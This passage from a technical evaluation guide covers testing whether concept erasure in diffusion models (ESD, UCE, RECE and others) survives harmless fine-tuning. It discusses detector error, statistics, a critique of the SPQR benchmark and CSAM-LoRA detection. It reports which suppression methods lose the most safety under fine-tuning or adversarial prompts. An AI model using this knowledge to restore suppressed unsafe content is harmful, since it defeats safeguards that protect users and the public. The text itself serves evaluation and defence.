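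The choice of prompts can change the result completely, as it did in Kim and colleagues' Pokémon test. Alam and colleagues measured ESD's robustness after fine-tuning (higher is better) as 0.684 on ViSU but only 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell. Testers should report results for each prompt set separately, because an average hides these differences.

The test should also include ordinary prompts. The studio's artists will ask for clothed characters, and they care most about whether nudity appears anyway. Kim and colleagues found with SDD that nudity can become more common on such prompts after harmless fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts also expose false alarms, because a detector that flags many pictures of clothed people is probably making mistakes.

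### Generating the pictures

The tester should give both models the same prompts and random seeds. A seed fixes the noise from which a picture starts, so each picture from the suppressed model has a counterpart from the fine-tuned one. The sampler, guidance scale, image size and number of denoising steps must also stay the same.

If the studio's captions contained a special word for its cartoon style, the tester should run the prompts both with and without that word, because the model may behave differently when the word is present. The tester should run a LoRA at the strength the studio uses. The pictures are also worth keeping, if the law allows it, so that someone can apply a better detector later.

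### What the detectors recognise

NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and the tester's choice of which parts count as nudity has a large effect on the measured rate. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and found them in 35% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for prompts made of a country's name and "body". The SDD paper used prompts of the same form and reported nudity in 74.2% of its base model's pictures. Different definitions of nudity probably explain much of the gap.

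Q16 covers a much broader range of content. It compares a picture's CLIP encoding with two learned reference points, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones. Results from Kim and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. When they applied ESD by full training and then fully fine-tuned the model on Pokémon, the share of nude pictures rose from 1.8% to 2.9%, while the share classed as unsafe rose from 9.2% to 13.6%.

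*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight detectors on about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures. It scored each detector by F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful pictures that the detector flags).

| Detector and category | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet, sexual content | 0.650 | 0.596 |
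| Q16, violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16, hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16, shocking content | 0.630 | 0.836 |

Q16 does not cover sexual content, so many researchers combine it with NudeNet and count a picture as unsafe if either detector flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for the pair. People also find this task hard. The human labellers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

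Alam and colleagues cite *UnsafeBench* as their reason for replacing Q16 with LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained to judge images. *UnsafeBench* supports only part of that decision, because it did not include LLaVA-Guard and so provides no evidence that LLaVA-Guard is better. Alam and colleagues also kept NudeNet, although it had the lowest overall F1 of the seven detectors that Qu and colleagues scored on sexual content.

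LLaVA-Guard takes a picture and a written policy and returns a rating, a category and a reason. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) defines nine categories, with separate ones for nudity and sexual content. A user can edit the policy, for example to allow nudity in medical pictures, but changing it between two measurements can make safety appear to drift when it hasn't. The tester should therefore save the exact policy text and note whether the detector has 0.5 or 7 billion weights. The smaller version takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one A100 graphics processor, or about 12 minutes for 10,000 pictures.

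### How far people agreed with the detectors

Alam and colleagues checked NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard together against human judgement. Three people labelled 250 pictures as safe or unsafe, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Category | F1 | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.86 | 12% | 10% |
| Violence | 0.82 | 14% | 17% |
| Weapons | 0.88 | 10% | 8% |
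| Brutality | 0.90 | 8% | 10% |
| Blood | 0.89 | 7% | 12% |
| Average | 0.87 | 10% | 11% |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe pictures that the detectors mark as harmful, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful pictures that they miss.

The F1 of 0.87 depends on how common harmful pictures are. The three nudity figures are consistent only if about 38% of the pictures in that category were harmful. If 2% of a suppressed model's pictures are harmful, the same error rates give an F1 of 0.23, because false alarms far outnumber correct detections.

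The sample is also small. If the 250 pictures were divided evenly among the categories, the nudity false-positive rate is based on three or four mistakes among about 30 safe pictures. The true rate could then plausibly be from 5% to 28%.

### Correcting for detector errors

Let $p$ be the true harmful-output rate, $a$ the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. The measured rate $m$ is

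$$m=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p).$$

With the nudity figures, $a=0.12$ and $b=0.10$, if 20 of every 1,000 pictures are harmful, the detectors correctly mark 18 of them and wrongly mark about 118 of the other 980. A true rate of 2% is therefore measured as 13.6%, and a true rate of 10% as 19.8%, so a real increase of 8 percentage points appears as 6.2.

Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{m-a}{1-a-b}.$$

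With these figures, the tester subtracts 0.12 from the measured rate and divides by 0.78. When harmful pictures are rare, the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate $a$. For a measured rate of 13.6%, an $a$ of 10% would give a true rate of 4.5%, while an $a$ of 14% would give a negative rate, which is impossible.

A detector's error rates on one set of pictures may not apply to another. By the formula, the measured rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate if the detector does better than chance. Yet Alam and colleagues' safety scores correspond to harmful-output rates of 0.2% for SalUn and 6.2% for RECE. The detectors must have had a far lower false-positive rate on those pictures than in the human check, perhaps because the check included more borderline cases.

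Fine-tuning on a new style can change the classifiers' error rates too. Qu and colleagues used an image generator to turn unsafe photographs into oil paintings, applying the style with increasing strength. NudeNet and Q16 generally detected fewer of the unsafe images as the style grew stronger, although people had confirmed that the content was unchanged. The test was small, with 17 original pictures and 153 altered versions, some of which were grids rather than paintings.

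The studio's cartoons could have the same effect. Suppose the true nudity rate rises from 2% to 10%, but the detector now misses 40% of nude pictures instead of 10%, while its false-positive rate stays at 12%. The measured rate goes from 13.6% to 16.8%, so a drift of 8 points is measured as 3.2. If instead the true nudity rate stays at 2% and the miss rate at 10%, but cartoon shapes raise the false-positive rate from 12% to 16%, the measured rate would rise by 3.9 points without any real drift.

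The safest remedy is to have people check pictures from both models without knowing which model made each one. In the example with 1,000 pictures, they would look at the 136 that the detector marked and find 18 harmful ones. If the detector misses 10% of harmful pictures, dividing 18 by 0.9 gives the correct total of 20. People have to measure the miss rate by checking harmful and unmarked pictures in the same style.

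### Sampling error

A rate measured on a limited number of pictures is uncertain even with a perfect detector. For $n$ independent pictures, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If 18 of 400 pictures are harmful, the rate is 4.5%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. For rates near zero, the Wilson interval, which is 2.9% to 7.0% in this example, is more accurate than this symmetric margin.

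As a rule of thumb, when a count is zero, the true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no unrequested suppressed objects in SalUn's roughly 2,000 pictures, so the true rate could have been as high as 0.15%. SDD's rate in the same test was 0.77%, but it had a spread of 0.93 points, so it is weak evidence that SDD's true rate is above zero.

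The margin assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same prompt are not. In Schramowski and colleagues' test, the prompt for Japan gave nude pictures more than 75% of the time, compared with the average of 35%. Generating more pictures for Japan would improve the estimate for that prompt but not for the others.

If each prompt has $k$ pictures and $\rho$ is the correlation between two pictures from the same prompt, the variance grows by a factor of $1+(k-1)\rho$. With 40 prompts, ten pictures each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 400 pictures give about as much precision as 108 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 2 to 3.9 points. Using 400 different prompts once each would be much better.

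Reusing the prompts and seeds makes it possible to compare pictures in pairs. Suppose that 8 of 400 pictures are harmful before fine-tuning and 18 after, and that 6 pairs are harmful both times. Then 12 pictures became harmful and 2 stopped being harmful, which gives a drift of 10 out of 400, or 2.5 points. With $u$ for the pictures that became harmful and $v$ for those that stopped, the 95% margin is

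$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}},$$

or 1.8 points here. Two unrelated sets of pictures with the same rates would have a margin of 2.5 points, so the tester could barely tell the drift from chance. If there are several pictures per prompt, the tester can instead draw whole prompts at random many times, with replacement, and see how much the drift varies.

These margins cover only the tester's two models. A second fine-tuning run on the same cartoons would give a slightly different model, so the tester should repeat the training with several seeds. The variation can be large. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' unsafe-content test, EraseDiff's result before fine-tuning was 31.7%, with a spread of 18 points across three seeds.

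### Measuring prompt-following and image quality

The tester also needs to know whether the model still works. Four measures are common, and each has blind spots.

| Measure | What it compares | Better result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | A picture and its prompt | Higher | Wrong counts, swapped roles, ugly details |
| FID | A set of generated pictures and a set of real ones | Lower | Pictures that don't match their prompts |
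| CLIP-I | Generated pictures and the customer's own, using CLIP | Higher | Small differences between similar subjects; copying |
| DINO | Generated pictures and the customer's own, using a network trained without labels | Higher | Copying; ignored parts of the prompt |

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the picture and the prompt. It works best on ordinary prompts, because a model that correctly draws something else when asked for nudity gets a low score.

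FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, passes both sets of pictures through an image-recognition network. It then compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the network's features for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) pictures:

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real pictures, and 1 and 0.5 in the generated ones, FID is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A model that keeps drawing the same good picture scores badly because its pictures vary too little. FID also depends on the number of pictures, so that number must be the same before and after fine-tuning.

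If the studio's cartoon training succeeds, FID against photographs should get worse, because the model now draws cartoons. Comparing the output with the training drawings too, as Kim and colleagues did with kernel inception distance, shows how well the model has learned the new style.

CLIP-I and DINO are metrics for personalised models, such as one trained with DreamBooth on a particular dog. Both average the similarity between generated pictures and the customer's photographs. CLIP-I may give a high score to any dog of the same breed, whereas DINO is better at telling individual dogs apart. A model that reproduces a training photograph scores very well on both, even if the prompt asked for the dog on a beach, so the CLIP score is also needed to check that pictures match their prompts.

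A tester doesn't have to write all this software, because the program library *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) runs nine measures on suppressed models. They include I2P, three kinds of adversarial attack, and FID and CLIP score on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They also include TIFA, which uses questions about a picture to check whether it contains what the prompt describes. The library accepts a user's own model files, so a tester can run it on the suppressed model before and after fine-tuning.

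### Why a damaged model looks safe

Suriyakumar and colleagues left SDD's broken model out of their unsafe-content results because a detector finds no nudity in random noise. They point out that without such a rule, a model that outputs only noise would get a perfect score for suppression.

Less extreme damage is harder to spot. In Alam and colleagues' tests, EraseDiff had a safety score of 0.988 out of 1, but its quality score of 0.050 was the lowest of the eleven methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary photographs then improved its FID, where lower is better, by 216.8. ScissorHands improved by 102.4, while RECE and MACE, which had done much less damage, improved by only 1.4 and 0.8. By Alam and colleagues' formula, EraseDiff's harmful-output rate did not rise on ViSU, so restoring a model's image quality doesn't always bring the harmful content back.

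When the harmful-output rate rises, a tester should check how much of the rise is due to the model drawing better. Suppose a damaged model draws a recognisable person in 100 of 1,000 pictures, and 5 of those people are nude. After fine-tuning, it draws people in 900 of 1,000 pictures, and 45 are nude. The harmful-output rate has risen from 0.5% to 4.5%, but 5% of the people are nude in both cases. Reporting both rates shows that the suppression is no weaker than before, even though users now get nine times as many nude pictures.

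Utility scores should therefore appear beside the safety rate. Some benchmarks combine the two into a single score, but that can hide which one changed. A standard test also needs a minimum image quality below which a low harmful-output rate doesn't count as success.

### Content that nobody may lawfully generate

Generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and many other countries, even for a safety test (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, July 2026), so a tester can't measure how often a model produces it by generating and counting pictures. Tests for adult nudity also need care, because a model may produce an illegal picture by accident. Before starting, the tester should take legal advice, remove prompts that describe people of childlike or ambiguous age, and specify adults in the remaining prompts.

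The method in that announcement looks for signs that a LoRA was trained on such material, without producing a picture. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, call it Gaussian probing. The auditor adds the LoRA to its base model, feeds in random noise and runs the denoising steps without a written prompt. At each step, the program records the activity $H$ inside the network, but it never turns the result into an image. It then averages over $m$ noise samples $\nu_j$ and $T$ steps:

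$$\Phi=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H^{(t)}(\nu_j).$$

A simple classifier learns from labelled LoRAs which values of $\Phi$ indicate harmful training. Authorised organisations held the illegal LoRAs, and the researchers neither possessed nor made any of the material.

The method caught every illegal LoRA: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for XL and 74 for FLUX.1. Because these samples are small, the true miss rate could still be about 15% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 4% for FLUX.1. The "100 percent accuracy" reported by WebWire covers only the illegal LoRAs. The method also wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless LoRAs for FLUX.1 and under 1% for the two Stable Diffusion models. At that rate, a site that screened 100,000 harmless FLUX.1 uploads would have about 4,200 false alarms to review.

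Another method, from *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), analyzes a LoRA's weights without running the image model. It extracts the strongest output direction from each of the LoRA's cross-attention updates. In the simplest case, the update is $\gamma wa^\top$, where $a$ is the input that triggers it, $w$ is what it adds to the picture's features, and $\gamma$ is its strength. The extracted direction is $w$ whatever the value of $\gamma$, so someone can't hide a LoRA's purpose just by rescaling its weights.

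Africa and colleagues tested this lawfully by using apparent age as a stand-in. They trained 300 LoRAs on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. A classifier separated the groups with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not test LoRAs trained on illegal material, so their evidence is less direct than that of Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues.

The studio can't use either method to determine whether its cartoon training has restored an illegal capability. Both methods detect signs of what a LoRA was trained on, and the studio's LoRA was trained only on cartoons. Gaussian probing is also untested on pretrained models without a LoRA. To adapt either method, researchers would need many harmlessly fine-tuned models in which a lawful concept, such as adult nudity, had returned to different degrees. They could then test whether the internal signals predict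 how often a detector finds the concept in each model's images.

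## The SPQR benchmark and how to read its scores

SPQR is a benchmark for comparing suppression methods that includes a test of harmless fine-tuning. It gives each method a single score between 0 and 1. In the main comparison, RECE scores 0.956 and Forget-Me-Not scores 0.392. The formula for the part of the score that measures fine-tuning doesn't fit the published results, so a company choosing a method for its customers needs to read the scores carefully rather than simply pick the highest.

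Alam and colleagues published SPQR in November 2025 and have since revised it. They compare it with four earlier benchmarks of safety or concept suppression, none of which involves fine-tuning the model on harmless data.

### The main experiment

Alam and colleagues imitated an "unintentional attacker" like the games studio by training eleven suppressed versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO. They call this the general setting. In the main comparison, training could change every weight of the image network and ran for 10 to 20 passes through the photographs, or roughly 3,100 to 6,300 steps at 16 pictures per step.

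The SPQR researchers gave each model unsafe prompts from ViSU before and after harmless fine-tuning. They used NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, which they had checked against human labels, to identify harmful images. In other runs, they varied the fine-tuning method, the language of the captions and the subject of the images.

### The four scores and how they are combined

SPQR stands for safety, prompt adherence, quality and robustness. The harmful-output rate is $h_0$ before fine-tuning and $h_1$ after it.

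| Score | What it measures | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, $S$ | How rarely the suppressed model makes harmful pictures | $1-h_0$ |
| Prompt adherence, $P$ | How well pictures match ordinary prompts | CLIP score |
| Quality, $Q$ | How good the pictures look | FID, converted to a scale where higher is better |
| Robustness, $R$ | How well safety survives fine-tuning | $1/(1+e^{D})$, where $D$ is the drift $h_1-h_0$ |

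The combined score is the harmonic mean of the four:

$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1R}.$$

A harmonic mean is pulled strongly towards the lowest score. If three scores are 0.95 and the fourth is 0.15, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 0.41. This suits a safety benchmark, because good pictures shouldn't make up for lost suppression of unsafe content.

The two scores at the start of this section show the effect. For RECE, the four reciprocals must add up to 4 / 0.956 = 4.18. Its $S$ of 0.938 contributes 1.07 and its $R$ of 0.980 contributes 1.02. That leaves 2.10 for $P$ and $Q$ together, so both are around 0.95 and RECE has no weak score.

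The reciprocals of Forget-Me-Not's four scores add up to 4 / 0.392 = 10.20. Its $R$ of 0.149 contributes 6.71 of that, or about two thirds. The other three scores average around 0.86, so almost the whole gap between the two methods comes from $R$.

$S$, $P$ and $Q$ all describe the suppressed model before fine-tuning. Alam and colleagues use the same three values in their results for other backbones, whatever the model was later trained on. Only $R$ depends on the fine-tuning, so the combined score doesn't fall if fine-tuning ruins the model's pictures.

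### The ranking on general data

RECE has the highest combined score on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Alam and colleagues report that MACE and UCE follow closely. EraseDiff is near the bottom because its quality score is 0.050. The reciprocal of that score is 20, which limits the combined score to 0.17 even if the other three scores are perfect.

The robustness scores for all eleven methods after full training on COCO are below. The measurement was also repeated with two other sets of unsafe prompts, I2P and the adversarial set Ring-A-Bell.

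| Method | $R$ on ViSU | $R$ on I2P | $R$ on Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.727 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.670 | 0.384 |
| EraseDiff | 0.726 | 0.607 | 0.724 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.670 | 0.587 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.020 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.670 | 0.427 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.819 | 0.726 |
| ScissorHands | 0.477 | 0.607 | 0.057 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.741 | 0.527 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
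| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.497 | 0.016 |

RECE ranks first on all three sets, but only narrowly on Ring-A-Bell. UCE drops from second on ViSU to seventh on Ring-A-Bell, while MACE rises from seventh to second. The ViSU ranking is therefore a poor guide for a company whose users may attack the model with adversarial prompts.

Alam and colleagues' scores are more useful than their explanations of why the top methods do well. They credit UCE with a "contrastive erasure objective", but UCE solves a least-squares equation with no contrastive objective. Its preservation terms, which RECE inherits, are a more plausible reason for its high score. They also suggest that MACE holds up on Ring-A-Bell because of adversarial training, which MACE doesn't use.

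### Results on other backbones

Alam and colleagues repeated the general-data test for four methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL:

| Method | $R$ on 1.5 | $R$ on 2.1 | $R$ on XL | SPQR on 2.1 | SPQR on XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.861 | 0.606 | 0.621 |
| SPM | 0.684 | 0.692 | 0.611 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.688 | 0.603 | 0.572 | 0.574 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.338 | 0.358 |

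The order is the same on both newer models, with UCE well ahead of AdvUnlearn. Their safety scores are close before fine-tuning (on XL, $S$ is 0.944 for UCE and 0.925 for AdvUnlearn), so testing only at that stage would have missed most of the difference between them.

The benchmark also covers Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. UCE and RECE need adapting for these models, so their scores there apply to the adapted versions.

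The combined scores on 2.1 and XL are not directly comparable with RECE's much higher 0.956 on 1.5, because $P$ is on a different scale. For UCE on XL, $P$ is 0.318, which is an ordinary CLIP score for a picture that matches its prompt well. At that value, the combined score can't exceed 0.65 even if every other component is perfect, so UCE's 0.621 is close to the maximum. RECE's 0.956 is possible only if $P$ has been rescaled so that good values lie near 1.

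This probably also explains why RECE has two different combined scores for the same experiment, 0.956 in the main results table and 0.608 in the discussion. With RECE's $S$ and $R$, a quality score of 0.95 and an unscaled CLIP score of 0.29, the harmonic mean is 0.607, so the lower score seems to come from a calculation without the rescaling. Two SPQR scores are therefore comparable only if $P$ is on the same scale in both.

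### Does image quality rise as safety falls?

Alam and colleagues report that all eleven models scored higher on usefulness, a combined measure of prompt adherence and image quality, after training on COCO. EraseDiff improved most because it had been the most damaged of the eleven. The researchers warn that such gains can hide a loss of safety.

The warning is reasonable, but harmless fine-tuning does not always improve a model's pictures. Training on COCO should improve ordinary photographs because COCO consists of them. In Li and colleagues' DreamBooth test with four dog pictures, however, FID on 10,000 COCO captions got worse for ESD (from 32.8 to 35.3), UCE (35.6 to 37.4), Forget-Me-Not (34.5 to 36.5) and SPM (33.4 to 36.0), although all four CLIP scores rose slightly. Guns, the suppressed concept, also became more frequent in all four, so safety can fall whether FID improves or worsens.

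It is harder to say how often safety fell in the SPQR experiment. By the benchmark's formula, an $R$ above 0.5 means that harmful pictures became rarer after fine-tuning. Seven of the eleven methods score above 0.5 on ViSU, so according to the formula most of the models became both more useful and safer.

### Why the robustness scores don't fit the formula

If fine-tuning has no effect, the drift $D$ is zero and $R=1/(1+1)=0.5$. More harm lowers $R$, and less harm raises it.

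The size of the effect depends on whether drift is measured as a fraction or in percentage points. If the formula is right, it must be in percentage points. As a fraction (0.08 for 8 percentage points), drift can only range from −1 to 1, which would keep $R$ between 0.27 and 0.73, but four of the eleven scores on ViSU are outside that range. In percentage points, RECE's 0.980 means a fall of 3.9 points, from 6.2% harmful pictures to 2.3%, which is possible.

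SalUn's score is not possible. Its $S$ of 0.998 means that 0.2% of its pictures were harmful before fine-tuning. The most that fine-tuning could do is remove that 0.2%, a drift of −0.2 points, so

$$R\le\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}}=0.55.$$

Alam and colleagues report 0.726 after full training, which would require a fall of about one point, five times the most SalUn could lose. They report 1.000 after LoRA training, which would require a fall of at least 7.6 points.

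EraseDiff has the same problem. Its $S$ of 0.988 limits $R$ to 0.77, but its score after LoRA training is 0.942. MACE scores 0.979 after training on Arabic captions, which implies a fall of 3.8 points, again more than its starting rate allows.

If SalUn's $R$ on ViSU were lowered to 0.55, the highest possible value, and $P$ and $Q$ were 0.95, its combined score would fall from 0.89 to 0.81. SalUn would then drop from joint third place to below ESD and SPM.

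### What the formula would reward

Even if the scores did fit the formula, it would favour methods that start out less safe. Compare two models with perfect pictures:

| | Harmful before | Harmful after | $S$ | $R$ | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 6.2% | 2.3% | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.98 |

Model A never makes a harmful picture, before or after fine-tuning. It still scores much lower than Model B because its count of harmful pictures starts at zero and cannot fall. A model that starts with perfect suppression can score at most 0.80, well below RECE's 0.956.

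With drift in percentage points, small drifts also change $R$ a lot, while large drifts all get nearly the same score. One extra false alarm per 100 pictures lowers $R$ from 0.50 to 0.27. In the earlier example with 400 pairs of pictures, the margin of error on the drift was 1.8 points, so a model with no real drift could easily score anywhere from 0.14 to 0.86. Nine of the eleven ViSU scores fall in that range. With ten times as many pictures, the range would still be 0.36 to 0.64.

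At the other extreme, every large loss scores close to zero. In a ten-stage test by Aladawi and colleagues, who include two of SPQR's creators, a classifier's detection rate for golf balls rose from about 5% to a peak of 75% with ESD-u. With UCE, the rate for Van Gogh's style rose from 11% to 24%, and the team still classes that model as robust. $R$ would be 0.000 for both, even though the results are very different.

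### Another possible meaning of R

The published scores may follow a simpler definition, in which $R$ is the share of pictures that are safe after fine-tuning, $1-h_1$. $R$ would then be the safety score measured a second time. This would remove the conflict over SalUn, because a score of 1.000 after LoRA training would mean only that the detectors found no harmful pictures.

The two definitions lead to very different conclusions about the same score:

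| Method | $R$ on ViSU | Drift by the printed formula | Harmful pictures after fine-tuning if $R=1-h_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | −3.9 points | 2.0% |
| UCE | 0.942 | −2.8 points | 5.8% |
| SalUn | 0.726 | −1.0 point (impossible) | 27.4% |
| ESD | 0.684 | −0.8 points | 31.6% |
| ScissorHands | 0.477 | +0.1 points | 52.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | +1.7 points | 85.1% |

By the printed formula, the worst method in the benchmark got worse by less than two percentage points. Alam and colleagues call that result a severe collapse, which fits the last column much better. They also write that EraseDiff lost safety in almost every category of harm, although by the formula its score of 0.726 would mean it became safer. They call the $R$ values "safety scores" when they compare the three prompt sets.

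The gun results from Li and colleagues' DreamBooth test give an independent comparison for four of the methods:

| Method | $R$ in SPQR, ViSU | Guns before | Guns after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.942 | 8% | 10% | +2 points |
| ESD | 0.684 | 2% | 24% | +22 points |
| SPM | 0.684 | 22% | 24% | +2 points |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 26% | 30% | +4 points |

The $R$ scores rank the four methods in the same order as the share of guns after fine-tuning, including the tie between ESD and SPM, but not by how much that share changed. ESD lost by far the most suppression, while Forget-Me-Not lost little but had suppressed guns poorly from the start. With LoRA training, the order again matches the final share of guns, but the order with Custom Diffusion doesn't match SPQR's results for cross-attention training, the closest equivalent. Because the two studies use different concepts, prompts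 and training pictures, this is only a hint that $R$ measures the final level of harm rather than the change caused by fine-tuning.

Another reason to doubt the simpler definition is that it would mean AdvUnlearn, with an $R$ of 0.100 on I2P, made harmful pictures for 90% of those prompts after training on COCO. Li, Gu and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, found nudity in only 36% of the base model's pictures for I2P's sexual prompts. SPQR's detectors cover more kinds of harm, but it would still be surprising for a fine-tuned model to be so much worse than the base model.

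RECE is hard to reconcile with either definition. Its harmful-output rate falls after fine-tuning from 6.2% to 2.3% by the formula, or to 2.0% if $R$ is the share of safe pictures. But Alam and colleagues reported that applying the suppression methods again after fine-tuning recovered 86% of RECE's original safety, which implies that fine-tuning had made it less safe.

So no single definition fits everything in the paper. The revision doesn't resolve this, and it repeats the first version's scores for different LoRA sizes. The two harmful-output rates behind each score would show which definition was used.

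Until those rates are available, the top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the middle. RECE and UCE do well under both definitions, and Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that UCE lost very little suppression. AdvUnlearn and Forget-Me-Not do badly under both. Whether a provider could accept EraseDiff, SalUn, ESD, SPM and MACE depends on the definition, because the printed formula implies a small improvement, while the simpler definition implies that 27% to 34% of their pictures became harmful.

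### Quality scores that depend on the competition

$Q$ has a different weakness, in that a method's score can change when another method is added to the comparison or removed from it. FID has no natural upper limit, so Alam and colleagues convert it to a score using the methods being compared.

A simple scale could give the best FID in the comparison a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. If three methods have FIDs of 30, 40 and 230, the middle one scores (230 − 40) / (230 − 30) = 0.95. If a method with an FID of 50 replaces the worst one, the middle one scores (50 − 40) / (50 − 30) = 0.50, even though its pictures haven't changed. If its other three scores are 0.95 each, its combined score falls from 0.95 to 0.78.

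The actual scale is slightly different, since the worst method, EraseDiff, receives 0.050 rather than zero. But EraseDiff is still an outlier that stretches the scale, so methods with noticeably different image quality can all appear nearly perfect next to it. Its FID was very poor before fine-tuning, as the huge improvement afterward shows. Anyone who adds a new method to the benchmark should keep the original scale or recalculate $Q$ for every method.

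Both $P$ and $Q$ can also miss real damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises the use of FID and CLIP scores to show that a suppressed model still works. In a more detailed evaluation, safety-trained models had lost much of their ability to depict the finer meaning of a prompt. The paper attributes this to text encodings that have collapsed together, making different descriptions harder for the model to distinguish. A model that confuses a knight holding a sword with a knight beside a sword may be useless to the games studio, even if its $P$ and $Q$ look fine.

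### One training run per result

Alam and colleagues list one random seed, 42, for all their fine-tuning, so the scores don't show how much a second run on the same photographs would differ. Variation as large as the 18-point spread for EraseDiff in Suriyakumar and colleagues' test could easily reorder the middle of the SPQR ranking.

Some of the scores also agree more closely than one would expect. For all four methods, $R$ differs by 0.008 or less between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which have different text encoders and training data. On I2P, EraseDiff, ScissorHands and ESD all score exactly 0.607, and SalUn, SPM and UCE all score exactly 0.670. Three-way ties to three decimal places are unlikely if each score comes from thousands of pictures, but they could result from a small number of test pictures or from copying errors. The tables contain at least one small inconsistency that could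 be a copying error, since ESD's score for the standard LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 0.950 in one table and 0.942 in another.

### The authors' advice and its limits

Alam and colleagues tested the combined score's sensitivity and advise readers to look at the four scores separately. They describe SPQR scores as "relative measures within a defined protocol", not absolute measures of safety. They also acknowledge that their detectors can misjudge pictures such as artistic nudes and medical images.

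Reading the scores separately solves part of the problem. It shows that EraseDiff's weakness is image quality and AdvUnlearn's is fine-tuning. Companies can also focus on the scores that matter to them. One that sells fine-tuning as a service may care mostly about $R$, while one that never releases its weights or retrains its model may care only about the other three.

The choice of average doesn't seem to matter much either. Using an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean gives scores on Stable Diffusion XL of 0.76 for UCE, 0.71 for ESD, 0.70 for SPM and 0.56 for AdvUnlearn. ESD and SPM swap places, but they were already almost tied. The main difference is that AdvUnlearn's poor robustness lowers its score less, which is a good argument for the harmonic mean.

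$R$ itself remains ambiguous even if readers follow the advice or use a different average. A reader who looks at SalUn's four scores separately still finds an $R$ of 0.726 and can't tell whether fine-tuning made the model slightly safer or left more than a quarter of its pictures harmful. Describing the scores as relative doesn't help, because how a method compares with the others also depends on what $R$ measures. To make its own decision, a company should therefore ask for each method's harmful-output rate before and after fine-tuning, with the number of pictures behind each rate.

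## Choosing the fine-tuning runs: LoRA, full training and the data

A harmful-output rate measured after fine-tuning describes only one training run. The same suppressed model may give a very different rate if the customer uses another training method, trains for longer or uploads different pictures. No single run is the worst case for every suppression method, so a tester needs several runs that resemble what customers do.

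Much of the evidence on these choices comes from SPQR, whose robustness score $R$ can be read in two ways. On either reading, a lower $R$ for the same suppression method indicates more harmful pictures after fine-tuning, so the scores can be used to rank different runs of one method but not to measure how much they differ.

### LoRA or full training

A LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and leaves the suppressed weights frozen, so it might do less damage. Two results for ESD fit this. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a fully trained ESD model on Pokémon pictures, its share of unsafe images rose with full training but not with a LoRA. Alam and colleagues report an $R$ of 0.950 for ESD after LoRA training and 0.684 after full training.

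But a LoRA can also undo ESD almost completely. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used a LoRA to fine-tune an ESD model on portraits of other celebrities, recognition of the suppressed celebrities rose to 95%.

The way the developer applied the suppression may matter as well. Kim and colleagues compared three combinations, all with ESD and Pokémon pictures:

| Suppression | Fine-tuning | Unsafe images | Nude images |
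|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | Full training | 9.20% → 13.6% | 1.80% → 2.88% |
| Full training | LoRA | 9.20% → 8.92% | 1.80% → 2.28% |
| LoRA | LoRA | 3.90% → 20.02% | 0.74% → 5.78% |
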